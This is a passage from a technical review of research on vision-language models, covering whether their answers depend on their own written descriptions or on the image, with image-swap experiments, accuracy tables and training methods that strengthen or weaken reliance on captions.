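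For example, on the balanced set, 1,410 of Molmo-7B-D's 1,600 rationales still stated a relation after Zhang removed the conclusions, and 1,312 of those relations were true. W is therefore 93.0%, while D was 88.1%, so writing the relation added about 5 points. But the final answers agreed with only 79.2% of the true relations, which lowered accuracy by 19.4 points. They also contradicted 28.6% of the false ones, which raised it by 2.0. A is therefore −17.4, and the change on these questions is −12.4 points. Reasoning also lowered accuracy on the 190 questions without a stated relation, so the change over all 1,600 was −13.1 points.

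Other combinations of model and questions have quite different profiles:

| Model and set | Written relation minus direct answer | Answer step | Change over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D, balanced set | +5.0 | −17.4 | −13.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Synthetic Depth | −21.5 | +0.7 | −20.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, balanced set | −5.7 | −0.1 | −6.0 |
| InternVL3-8B, balanced set | +12.4 | −6.3 | +4.8 |

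Molmo-7B-D and Qwen3-VL-8B both lost a lot of accuracy, but for different reasons. The spatial relations in Molmo-7B-D's descriptions were more accurate than its direct answers, but it then misused them. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote false relations and followed them. Correcting the descriptions would therefore help Qwen3-VL-8B but do little for Molmo-7B-D.

InternVL3-8B gained partly because writing weakened its reliance on the "lower is closer" shortcut, an effect Zhang found in all 13 open models tested for it. Relying less on the shortcut helps when height is misleading, as it is in half the balanced set. On Synthetic Depth, where size is a dependable clue, direct answers may have used size, and writing seems to have weakened reliance on that too.

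The equation only divides up the answers, so it can't be wrong, but it is useful for locating the losses. Zhang also reports a correlation of 0.93 between the written relation's advantage and the change in accuracy, across 21 combinations of model and drawn scenes. That figure overstates the support for the account, because both quantities subtract the direct accuracy. Shuffling the written accuracies among the models still gives a correlation of 0.72.

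Depth questions about photographs are a better test, because the models rarely drew the wrong conclusion on them and A was close to zero. The advantage of the written relation alone predicted the change in accuracy to within 1.3 points on average. In 11 of 13 combinations of model and benchmark, the written relation was less accurate than the direct answer. On a broader set of 767 spatial questions, gains on some tasks offset losses on others and no model's accuracy changed significantly overall, so an average change near zero does not rule out strong dependence on the text.

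The same reasoning may explain why studies of other tasks disagree about whether writing helps. *Caption This, Reason That* reports that models which struggled to reason directly from images improved markedly when they reasoned over their own captions. Even an imperfect caption can help such a model, because its direct answers are weak. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning about medical images often did worse than direct answering. The loss could come from false descriptions or from wrong conclusions drawn from true ones, and accuracy alone can't show which.

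## Which models look at the image again

The open models in Zhang's image swaps had to answer immediately with an option letter. A model that can write more before answering might check the image first, and reasoning-trained VLMs often write that they are doing so, for example "Wait, let me check the figure again". *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answer follows the image after such a remark.

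### Changing the image before the check

The test has three steps:

1. The model receives image A and a question, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The researchers replace image A with image B, a similar picture with a different right answer.
3. They end the model's reply with a remark that it will check the figure again in case it has made a mistake, and the model continues from there.

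In one counting problem, a cube is purple in image A and cyan in image B. After the swap, the model kept counting a purple cube. But in a geometry problem where an angle changes from 60° to 50°, a model read the new value and corrected its answer to 130°.

The 800 image pairs come from four benchmarks of mathematics and expert subjects, with 200 from each. Image B is the benchmark's own picture. Annotators made image A by editing image B with Google's Nano Banana Pro, an image generator, and kept the resolution the same so that both pictures produce the same number of visual tokens. Five volunteers each looked at 50 pairs and found the relevant difference every time.

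After each swap, the researchers ran the whole sequence through the model again, so it processed the text from image A together with image B. That text was all that remained from image A, so leftover internal states can't explain an answer that fits image A.

| Model | Instruction-tuned, normal | After swap | Drop (points) | Reasoning-trained, normal | After swap | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
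| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% | 46.6% | 22.5 | 76.0% | 36.6% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% | 61.8% | 17.9 | 84.9% | 36.6% | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 70.5% | 49.6% | 20.9 | 81.1% | 26.6% | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 81.1% | 61.3% | 19.9 | 88.8% | 34.1% | 54.6 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0 | 69.8% | 27.4% | 42.4 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 63.3% | 29.0% | 34.3 | 79.9% | 19.6% | 60.3 |

The reasoning-trained version lost more accuracy in every pair. Shi and colleagues describe these versions as nearly three times as vulnerable, which fits the three larger Qwen models. For the other three pairs, the ratio is between 1.6 and 1.8, and Kimi-VL's reasoning-trained version was still the more accurate of the two after the swap. Among the reasoning-trained Qwen models, the largest lost more accuracy than the smallest, while size made little difference among the instruction-tuned ones.

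The size of these drops is slightly uncertain. The paper defines normal accuracy as accuracy on image B, but the figures in its main table match those it lists elsewhere for image A. If the image B figures were the baseline, ERNIE's reasoning-trained version would drop by 56.4 points instead of 60.3, and no drop in the table would change by more than 6.3 points.

The models' wrong answers after a swap often repeated earlier ones. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking got 80 questions wrong both before and after the swap, and made the same mistake on 72 of them. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct repeated 95 mistakes and made 90 new ones.

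The added remark could have affected the models' accuracy if its wording was unnatural for them. With ten other wordings, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking averaged 36.5% accuracy, close to the 34.1% with the original. The researchers also swapped the image wherever a model had written such a remark on its own. Accuracy stayed about the same for the reasoning-trained models but was lower for the instruction-tuned ones, falling from 61.3% to 53.1% for Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct.

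### Keeping less of the reasoning

In the main test, the stored reply ends with the model's answer to the question about image A. Zhang removed such conclusions because a model can copy them, so some of the drop may come from copying. Shi and colleagues didn't remove them, but they did repeat the swap with only the first part of the reasoning in place. These are the accuracies of Qwen3-VL-235B on MathVerse, the geometry benchmark:

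| Reasoning kept | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 96.5% |
| First quarter | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| First half | 77.0% | 39.0% |
| Three quarters | 67.5% | 27.0% |
| All | 63.5% | 22.5% |

The first quarter alone lowered the reasoning-trained model's score by 38 points. The opening of a geometry solution usually describes the diagram and seldom gives the final answer, so copying the answer probably isn't the main cause. A reasoning-trained model may, however, mention a likely answer early and spend the rest of its text checking it.

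Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the length of the reasoning. But each additional portion of text also adds claims about image A, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those claims from the effect of length. Text lengths also differ between columns, because a quarter of a reasoning-trained model's text can be longer than an instruction-tuned model's entire reply.

### When the user asks

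The same models did much better when the request to look again came from the user. The researchers ended the model's reply after its reasoning about image A and added a new user message, "Check the image again and re-examine." The input contained image B and the same stored reasoning as before.

They also tried three other additions to find out what makes the user's message effective. The first, placed inside the model's reply, was an official-looking "Image hash mismatch" warning that required a new inspection. The second was an empty user message, and the third was a string of random characters. No model answered any question correctly after the random string.

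| Addition after the reasoning | 8B, instruction-tuned | 8B, reasoning-trained | 235B, instruction-tuned | 235B, reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, let me check" in the model's reply | 46.6% | 36.6% | 61.3% | 34.1% |
| Warning in the model's reply | 48.4% | 43.3% | 63.1% | 47.8% |
| Empty user message | 48.6% | 33.3% | 64.0% | 37.9% |
| User asks for another look | 58.2% | 67.5% | 77.9% | 85.4% |
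| Normal accuracy | 69.1% | 76.0% | 81.1% | 88.8% |

The largest reasoning-trained model recovered nearly all its accuracy, so most of the loss can't be due to the length of the old reasoning or difficulty seeing image B. An empty message had almost no effect, so a new turn alone isn't enough to restore accuracy. The warning helped the reasoning-trained models somewhat, though its wording was close to an explicit statement that the image had changed.

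It is unclear whether the user's message works by directing the model to the image or by prompting a new round of reasoning, which the remark inside an apparently finished reply may not do. Another experiment supports a role for the image. Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on the image tokens while the model continued after its own remark, and accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the instruction-tuned version.

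This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zhang's finding that showing open models the image again after their reasoning hardly helped. In the second message, Zhang asked only for the final answer, and the models replied with just a letter. The image also hadn't changed, so a model could improve its answer only by correcting its own misreading.

Shi and colleagues could run only the user-message version on Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model whose interface doesn't accept prefills. It scored 88.5% normally and 86.1% after the swap. They used the summary of its thinking in place of the hidden reasoning, and they sent image B openly in the second message, which makes the change easier to notice. We can't tell from this result whether Gemini's own remarks about checking an image have any effect.

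### Closed models with their own text fixed

Zhang also ran the twin test on six closed models. Zhang gave each model its own text, with the conclusion removed, as an earlier turn, then asked in a new turn for only the option letter. All six ran at the lowest reasoning setting their interfaces allowed.

Most of these models answered nearly every question about the ordinary scenes correctly, so Zhang also drew harder scenes with thin overlaps, low contrast and distracting shapes. The table gives the image effect in points, based on 150 questions about each kind of scene.

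| Model | Hard scenes, direct | Hard scenes, new text for each image | Hard scenes, text fixed | Balanced set, direct | Balanced set, text fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 93.3 | 95.3 | 92.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.0 | 58.0 | 1.3 | 99.3 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14.0 | 21.3 | 2.7 | 76.0 | 12.8 |
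| HY4 | 18.0 | 44.0 | 4.1 | 76.7 | 10.7 |

Claude, GPT and Gemini followed the new image about as closely with their old text in the context as without it. They seldom mentioned that the two conflicted. Claude, for example, noted a correction in 8% of its replies about hard twins and 33% of those about the balanced set.

The other three models' answers followed their text rather than the image. For DeepSeek and HY4, the hard scenes are weak evidence of this because changing the image had little effect even on their direct answers. The balanced set is more informative because both models' direct answers changed with the image in about three quarters of cases. When Zhang removed conclusions from the text more thoroughly, the effect of changing the image on the balanced set rose to between 21 and 25 points in all three models. Conclusions left in the text therefore explain some of the result,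 but most of the difference from direct answers remains.

### Reasoning before the letter

The models also differed in how much they reasoned before giving the letter, so these results don't cleanly separate those that can look again from those that can't. Zhang queried Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 with reasoning off. Claude produced hidden reasoning on every call with a twin, even at its lowest setting. GPT-6-Astra did so on 145 of the 150 hard twins. Gemini doesn't report how much it reasons.

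HY4 returned some reasoning on 80 of 1,752 calls despite the setting. Without those calls, its image effect was 0.0 on the hard scenes and 8.8 on the balanced set, so including them doesn't change the conclusion.

The few pairs on which GPT-6-Astra used no reasoning tokens for either image give mixed evidence about whether it needs to reason to override its text. On five pairs of hard images, it gave the same answer to both images, which suggests that it does. On 59 pairs from the balanced set, its answer changed with the image every time, which shows that it can sometimes override the text without reasoning.

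Neither group is conclusive. Five pairs are too few, because even if GPT-6-Astra's answer changed in 45% of such pairs, a sample of five would contain no changes about one time in twenty. The model chose when to reason, so the 59 pairs are probably ones where the overlap was obvious.

A model may also reason partly because it has noticed the conflict. When GPT-6-Astra answered directly about hard scenes at the same setting, it reasoned on 29% of calls, compared with 97% when the twin contradicted its stored text. The contradiction may have caused the increase, but the longer conversation could have too. If the contradiction was the cause, the hidden reasoning might help the model resolve a conflict it had already noticed.

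We still need to test one model with reasoning on and off, using the same stored text and the same twins. This is feasible because Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash accept both settings. We can't assume reasoning would help them. On direct questions about the hard scenes, turning it on made Qwen3.8-Max slightly worse at telling which shape was in front and DeepSeek slightly better.

Shi and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning alone is not enough to make a model look at the image again. Their reasoning-trained models could keep writing after "let me check the figure again" but mostly stayed with the old picture. When the user asked them to check the image and they had room to write a reply, the largest models, including the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL-235B, recovered most of their accuracy. The closed models that kept to their text in Zhang's test had a new user turn but no request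 to check the image and no room to reason.

### Noticing a change and repairing a mistake

In ordinary use, the image stays the same, and a model would need to look again because its description was wrong. Success on a test that swaps the image is poor evidence that the model can correct such an error.

Before an image swap, the model usually describes the first image correctly. The second image then contradicts that description, and the model can often read the second image just as well. To correct a description that was wrong from the start, the model has to see something in the same image that it missed the first time. The feature that misled it is still there and may well mislead it again.

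On the hard scenes, Claude's image effect was 90.2 points for the 133 questions where its stored relation was true of the original image. It was −52.9 points for the other 17, where the relation was already false.

A negative effect needs some explanation. Suppose the hexagon is in front in the original image, but Claude wrote that the circle is. In the twin the circle really is in front, so the stored sentence has become true. These are the possible outcomes for a single question:

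- Claude follows its text and names the circle for both images. The image effect is 0.
- Claude reads both images correctly, naming the hexagon for the original and the circle for the twin. The effect is 100.
- Claude names the circle for the original and the hexagon for the twin, and is wrong both times. The effect is −100.

An average of −52.9 over 17 questions is a difference of nine answers. So on at least nine questions, Claude saw a twin that matched its text and still gave the answer that contradicted both, which it couldn't have done by simply following the text.

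The most likely explanation is that Claude looked at both images and misread them in the same way. The twin image swaps the two shapes but keeps the layout, so a misleading feature such as a shape's position would lead Claude to the circle in one image and the hexagon in the other. Zhang concludes that Claude succeeds with true relations because it notices that the image has changed, not because it repairs a false description. The negative effect also suggests that Claude was still using the image when it failed to repair the description.

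The other two models that followed the swapped image provide little evidence about repair. GPT-6-Astra had only four false relations among the 150 hard questions, with an image effect of 25.0, and Gemini-4-Argon had none. Tests with planted falsehoods don't supply the missing evidence, because the closed models that resisted false captions in Zhao and colleagues' study may have seen the relevant detail clearly, whereas a model's own errors tend to occur where it sees badly.

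### When the model can't see the detail

A model that doesn't correct a false claim may be ignoring the image, or it may be unable to see the detail that contradicts the claim. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) call this ambiguity the perceptibility confound and analyse it for AI judges, which are models that score another model's reasoning about an image.

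Suppose a chart has a bar at 40, and the reasoning under review puts it at 60. An experimenter redraws the bar at 60, so the claim becomes true, and checks whether the judge's verdict improves. If the verdict stays the same, the judge may have ignored the chart or failed to read the new bar. The usual score can't tell these apart:

Grounding score = share of verdicts that change when the edit reverses the truth − share that change after a harmless edit

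Khanbayov and Kurban add a baseline that uses the unedited image. The judge scores one piece of reasoning that describes the image correctly and another that contains a single false visual claim. The detection rate is how often the judge scores the correct one higher. A judge that can't see the image should do this at most half the time, provided the wording doesn't reveal the error.

Under some further assumptions, the detection rate equals the judge's accuracy at reading the original detail. The most important assumption is that the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of that one detail agrees with the claim. The researchers can then calculate how much accuracy the judge loses when it has to read the edited image:

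Loss after editing = detection rate − grounding score − share that change after a harmless edit

They applied this to nine judges. On their two larger datasets, the typical judge responded to only about 54% of the edits to details it could otherwise read. In six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the grounding score was below 0.20 even though the detection rate was above half. An auditor relying on the grounding score alone would have wrongly concluded that in these cases the judge wasn't using the image.

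In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-Vision on 22 science questions, the detection rate was 1.00 and the grounding score was 0.00. The scoring may partly explain this result. The researchers found that on this dataset, a judge's numerical score could change after an edit without crossing the threshold that changes its verdict, so the judge may have taken the edit into account. The case still shows that a grounding score of zero doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image.

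The detection rate can't show why an edit fails to change a verdict. As Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge, the judge may not have perceived the edit, or may have perceived it but given more weight to the text. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs the model's answer about the same image with no description in its context.

The same baseline works when a model fails to correct its own description. The experimenter asks the original question about the unchanged image in a fresh conversation, with the same allowance for reasoning. If the model now answers correctly, it can see the detail, and the description probably kept it from answering correctly before. If it makes the same mistake, its failure to correct the description is little evidence of whether it looked at the image again. When the question has only two possible answers, the model may guess correctly, so it should also get the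 twin right.

By this standard, many of Claude's errors on the hard scenes were probably visual. It wrote 88 false relations across the 576 hard questions, and in 68 of those cases its direct answer was wrong too. Only the other 20 are good candidates for a test of repair.

Poor image perception is a much less likely explanation for the failures in Shi and colleagues' study, since the models answered questions about image B well when given it alone. The researchers also tested an obvious change, replacing the original with a completely unrelated picture. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking detected the change in 35.6% of cases after its own remark about checking the figure, and in 98.3% when the user asked it to look again.

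## Training that strengthens or weakens reliance on the description

In most of the image-swap tests, open models followed their descriptions even when the image contradicted them. Training can change this. Some researchers want the description to contain everything the answer needs, while others want the answer to stay correct when the description is false, which requires the model to use something other than that description.

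### Rewarding captions that are enough on their own

Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same question. When they rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting, the model learned to write short, empty reasoning, which was enough for easy training questions but failed on harder ones. They therefore made Visionary-R1 write a detailed caption first.

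The caption has its own reward. The language-model part of the VLM tries to answer the question from the caption, without the image.

Reward = accuracy + format + 0.1 × caption

The caption term is 1 if this text-only answer is right and 0 if wrong. A caption could earn the reward by stating the solution, so in the text-only pass the language model has instructions to reject any caption that contains reasoning or conclusions.

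The researchers added the parts one at a time to see what each contributed. They trained on chart questions for the first two benchmarks below and on questions about everyday photographs for the last two.

| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 19.1% | 52.4% | 82.1% |
| Accuracy and format rewards | 59.0% | 18.2% | 54.2% | 82.6% |
| Caption required | 62.6% | 20.9% | 60.4% | 85.5% |
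| Caption required and rewarded | 64.6% | 22.7% | 62.9% | 87.6% |

Requiring a caption added 2.7 to 6.2 points, and rewarding the caption added another 1.8 to 2.5, so most of the improvement came from writing a caption at all.

GRPO includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. When this penalty was small and constant, the model wrote a short piece of reasoning in the caption section and left the reasoning section empty. A larger constant penalty eventually led to long, meaningless output. Starting with a high penalty and gradually lowering it avoided both problems. An experimenter who edits captions in such a model should first check that the caption section describes the image.

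In *See First, Answer Later*, Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-VL-2B only to describe whatever in the image is relevant to a question, without answering the question. A separate language model, the blind reader, then tries to answer using only the question and the description.

Reward = solved × honest × repetition factor

"Solved" is 1 if the blind reader answers correctly. "Honest" is 0 if the reader judges that the description simply states the answer, although a description may include a visual fact that happens to be the answer. The last factor is below 1 for repetitive text.

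After training on 5,000 questions, the blind reader's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 44.3% on MMStar and from 78.1% to 79.3% on POPE, which asks whether objects are present. The average length of the POPE descriptions also fell from 464 to 365 tokens. The researchers then gave the model the usual training in answering questions. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks was 0.5 to 3.8 points higher than with the usual training alone, depending on the data.

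### Why a sufficient caption may go unused

A caption is sufficient if someone who can't see the image could answer the question from it, but the model's own answer may not depend on it. A model that writes "The cup is red" and then takes the colour from the image when answering would still earn the full caption reward.

In the notation used earlier, with the question held fixed, the sufficiency condition in *See First, Answer Later* is:

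P(y | v) ≈ P(y | d)

The condition's left side is the answer from the image alone, and its right side is the answer from the description alone. In the describe-then-answer format, the model has both the image and the description, so the condition doesn't determine the text effect.

One of Xia and colleagues' examples illustrates the difference. The image is a stem-and-leaf plot, which splits each number into its tens and units, and the question is how many shipments had exactly 56 boxes. The answer is zero. When the model had been trained to write captions without a caption reward, its caption explained how the plot works but listed none of the numbers. The model still reasoned correctly that the row for the fifties has no 6, which its caption didn't say. With the caption reward, the caption listed all eleven numbers, and the model noted that 56 wasn't among them. This second caption is enough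 to answer the question, but the model could have checked either the list or the plot.

Two other training methods show how much a description's sufficiency for answering a question can differ from a model's use of it. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training a model to respond to an image more as it responds to a caption of that image. The trained model works without the caption, so its answer cannot depend on one. *Clarification as Supervision* (2025) instead describes training a captioner to serve a separate, text-only reasoner. The reasoner never sees the image, so any visual information in its answer has to come through the text.

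A sufficiency reward might still make a model use its description more. In *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), the same model writes the description and answers from it without the image, which implicitly rewards it for reasoning from text. The model could then do the same when the image is available. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) also reward captions that help a text-only model answer questions, but they aim to train a better captioner, so their results don't show whether a model uses its own caption.

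Neither Xia and colleagues nor Liu, Leng and colleagues edited a finished description to see whether the answer changed. Liu, Leng and colleagues corrupted the images instead. When they added partial noise to charts, their model kept 68% of its original accuracy, compared with 75% for a model without the description training. They interpret this as greater reliance on the image. But their model was more accurate on clean charts, at 59% against 52%, and both models scored about 40% on the noisy ones. Noise affects both the description and the model's direct use of the image, so this test can't separate their effects on the answer. A more direct test would change one number in the caption, keep the image the same, and compare the text effect before and after training.

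### Training on false descriptions

Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to recover from false descriptions. As in Zhao and colleagues' training on planted text, the model continues from a false start, but MIRA also rewards it for stating the correction. The researchers prepare each false description in four steps:

1. The model describes the parts of the image that are relevant to the question.
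2. GPT-5.4 changes details that the answer depends on, imitating plausible mistakes such as misreading a chart by one or two units. It may not change anything stated in the question.
3. A text-only model tries to answer from each version. The researchers keep the example only if the original description leads to the right answer and the altered one to a wrong answer.
4. They place the altered description at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there.

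The third step uses a blind reader to check that the false detail is relevant to the answer. This is a stronger guarantee than in many planted-text experiments, where the false claim may be irrelevant.

For each question with a false description, the model makes eight attempts. In four of them, the researchers follow the description with a remark that prompts the model to reconsider, such as "Wait, let's double check". GRPO can then compare the attempts that include a remark with those that don't.

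Reward = 0.4 × format + accuracy + 0.2 × correction × format × accuracy

The correction term is the share of planted errors that the reply explicitly rejects and replaces with the original detail, as scored by a judge model. It adds nothing if the final answer is wrong. The training data contained about 18,000 ordinary questions and roughly half as many examples with false descriptions.

In one training example, the planted text misdescribed how two resistors in a circuit were related. Without an added remark, the model first reasoned from the false relation, then explicitly corrected it and reached the right answer. Yin and colleagues caution that this example doesn't show how reliably the model makes such corrections.

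The researchers report an average gain of 7 points over the untrained model on four mathematics benchmarks. Their comparison runs show where it came from:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.6% |
| False descriptions only | 55.1% |
| False descriptions, remarks in every attempt | 55.8% |
| False descriptions, remarks in half the attempts | 56.7% |
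| Full method, with the correction reward | 57.2% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for about 5.5 of the 7 points. The full method added another 1.5, and on three other Qwen models it added between 0 and 3.1 points on each benchmark. These differences are small given that Zhao and colleagues found large variation between training runs that differed only in random seed.

False descriptions alone didn't help. Yin and colleagues explain that without the remarks, the model tended to ignore them and go straight to an answer, which earned the same accuracy reward. Something similar may explain SpaceR's right answers after wrong reasoning, described earlier.

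Even the full method's gain may come partly from making easy questions harder, not only from checking the image. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt earns the same reward, which often happens with easy questions. A false description makes some attempts fail, so the model has something to learn from. Yin and colleagues give this as one reason their method works.

A more direct test used new examples with planted descriptions and a separate sample of ordinary questions. After training, accuracy rose from 19.5% to 50.7% when the planted description was false, and from 43.5% to 68.7% on ordinary questions. The gap shrank only from 24 to 18 points, so false descriptions still appeared to mislead the trained model often.

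In another test on 500 planted examples, adding a remark raised the share of replies in which the model reconsidered the description from 42% to about 90%, but accuracy rose only from 42% to 55%. The training also led to more mistaken corrections on MathVerse, with 42 in 3,940 replies, compared with 12 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Training on answers that follow the image

Zhang tested a narrower form of training on a single model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The model received an image and one of its own earlier rationales, with the conclusion removed, and learned to give the option letter that was right for that image. The training didn't reward it for writing anything else.

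All the training images were computer-drawn. They comprised 1,512 pairs of overlapping scenes in which the twin reversed the depth order, and 1,008 pairs of left-right mirror images. Zhang used them to make two training sets of 5,040 examples each:

- In the matched set, each rationale appeared with the image it was written for. The text contradicted the right answer in only 13.3% of examples, where the model had made a mistake.
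- In the counterfactual set, each rationale appeared once with its own image and once with the twin, so the text contradicted the right answer in half the examples.

Zhang then repeated the image swaps on photographs, using rationales from the untrained model. The composites are the pasted photographic objects described earlier. Zhang also replaced the image with a plain grey picture to see what the model did when the image was no help.

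| Test | Before training | Matched set | Counterfactual set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image effect, composites (points) | 2.9 | 51.7 | 58.9 |
| Image effect, mirrored photographs (points) | 1.3 | 90.7 | 93.4 |
| Followed the text with a grey image, composites | 96.3% | 83.7% | 65.6% |
| Followed the text with a grey image, mirrored photographs | 100.0% | 95.9% | 57.1% |

Both sets made the answers follow the image, even though the model had trained only on drawings. The matched set did nearly as well as the counterfactual one, with far fewer contradictions between text and answer. When the image was grey, the model trained on the matched set still usually followed the description, which is useful because the description is then the only source of information about the original scene. The counterfactual set taught the model to discount its text even then. On the drawn scenes, however, both versions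 followed the text much less often with a grey image (62–67% for the matched set and 43–44% for the counterfactual one).

The training also removed the accuracy loss from reasoning. On the main pool of spatial questions, writing a rationale lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 3.0 points, but made almost no difference after training on either set. This result is more relevant to ordinary use than the image swaps, because any false claims are the model's own. The trained model may have written fewer false claims or overridden more of them.

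Training made the model less accurate on some questions it could already answer. Zhang took 469 questions from a separate set that the untrained model had answered correctly both directly and after reasoning. Given the old rationales, the untrained model answered 98.9% correctly, compared with 96.2% after matched training and 92.8% after counterfactual training. Direct accuracy rose by about 3 points on a large pool of natural images but didn't improve on the separate set.

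This pilot tested one model on two-option spatial questions. Training also used left-or-right questions and mirroring, so the mirrored photographs test whether the skill transfers to a new kind of picture, not to a new kind of question. It is still unknown whether the same training would help a model override a misread chart or a wrong count.

### Remedies without training

Zhang also tried several remedies that leave the model unchanged and don't require knowing the right answer. None was more accurate than direct answering on average across the sets tested.

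One remedy is to regenerate any sentence of the rationale that moves the model away from its direct answer. The method first records the direct answer, then checks the probability of that answer after each sentence. If a sentence lowers the probability below one half, the model writes that sentence again, up to four times, until the probability no longer falls below one half. If every attempt fails, the model leaves the sentence out and continues.

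In the six combinations of model and question set where reasoning had significantly lowered accuracy, this recovered 9.8 to 21.8 points. But across all 12 combinations, accuracy ranged from 6.4 points below that of direct answers to 0.6 points above it. It also lost 59% to 96% of the corrections that reasoning would have made, because it preserves the direct answer even when that answer is wrong.

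Another remedy replaces free prose with a structured scene record. The model records the two objects' names and positions, which one is partly hidden and which is in front, and then answers. On Synthetic Depth, this recovered 13.2 to 19.6 points of the accuracy five models lost to reasoning, but two of them remained well below their direct accuracy. The structured format didn't make the recorded facts more accurate. On the occlusion twins, the models named the front object correctly only 50% to 73% of the time, and much of the record reflected the "lower is closer" shortcut rather than the overlap.

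Zhang also had a program, instead of the model, work out the answer from the last relation in the rationale. Averaged over seven models, this beat direct answering by 4.0 points on the balanced set, where models often draw the wrong conclusion from a true relation. It was 13.0 points worse on Synthetic Depth and 5.4 points worse on depth questions about photographs, where the written relations were often false. Prompting the models to examine the image first lowered accuracy on both the balanced set and the photographs.

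### What the description tells its reader

Suppose a hexagon is in front of a circle, but the model writes that the circle is in front. If the model follows its description, it wrongly answers "circle", but a reader who compares the description with the image can find the mistake that caused this. If the model overrides its description, it correctly answers "hexagon", but the description supports "circle", so the reader can't tell from it why the model answered as it did. The reader gets both a right answer and a possible reason for it only if the model states a correction, such as "the hexagon's outline is unbroken, so it is in front after all".

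Zhang's pilot trains only the option letter, so it doesn't encourage such corrections. Claude Opus 5.5 also seldom mentioned a correction when it overrode its old text in the image swaps. MIRA does reward stated corrections, but its model still left some out. After false descriptions, the model answered 50.7% of questions correctly but explicitly reconsidered something in only 43.0% of replies, so at least 7.7% of its replies, or about one in seven of the correct ones, were right without any stated reconsideration.

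Rewarding agreement between the answer and the text made the model in Zhao and colleagues' experiments more likely to follow misleading text. Zhang's program derives the answer entirely from the text, so it loses accuracy whenever the text is less accurate than a direct answer. The method that redraws sentences selects ones that preserve an answer the model had already reached. The text and the answer therefore usually agree, and a reader could easily mistake the text for the reason behind the answer.

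A sufficient description is useful even if the model didn't use it. If a caption lists every number in a plot, a person can check the list against the plot, work out the answer independently, and have good grounds for accepting or rejecting the model's answer. But the caption doesn't explain how the model reached that answer, so it could mislead someone investigating why the model makes certain mistakes.

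The two aims are compatible if the model repairs its description before answering and then uses the repaired version. MIRA comes closest to this, since its judge checks that the reply rejects the false detail and restores the true one. But this check doesn't show whether the answer depends on the restored detail or whether the model got both from the image separately. An experimenter could test this by letting the model write its correction, changing the corrected detail, removing everything after it, and seeing whether the model's new answer matches the change.
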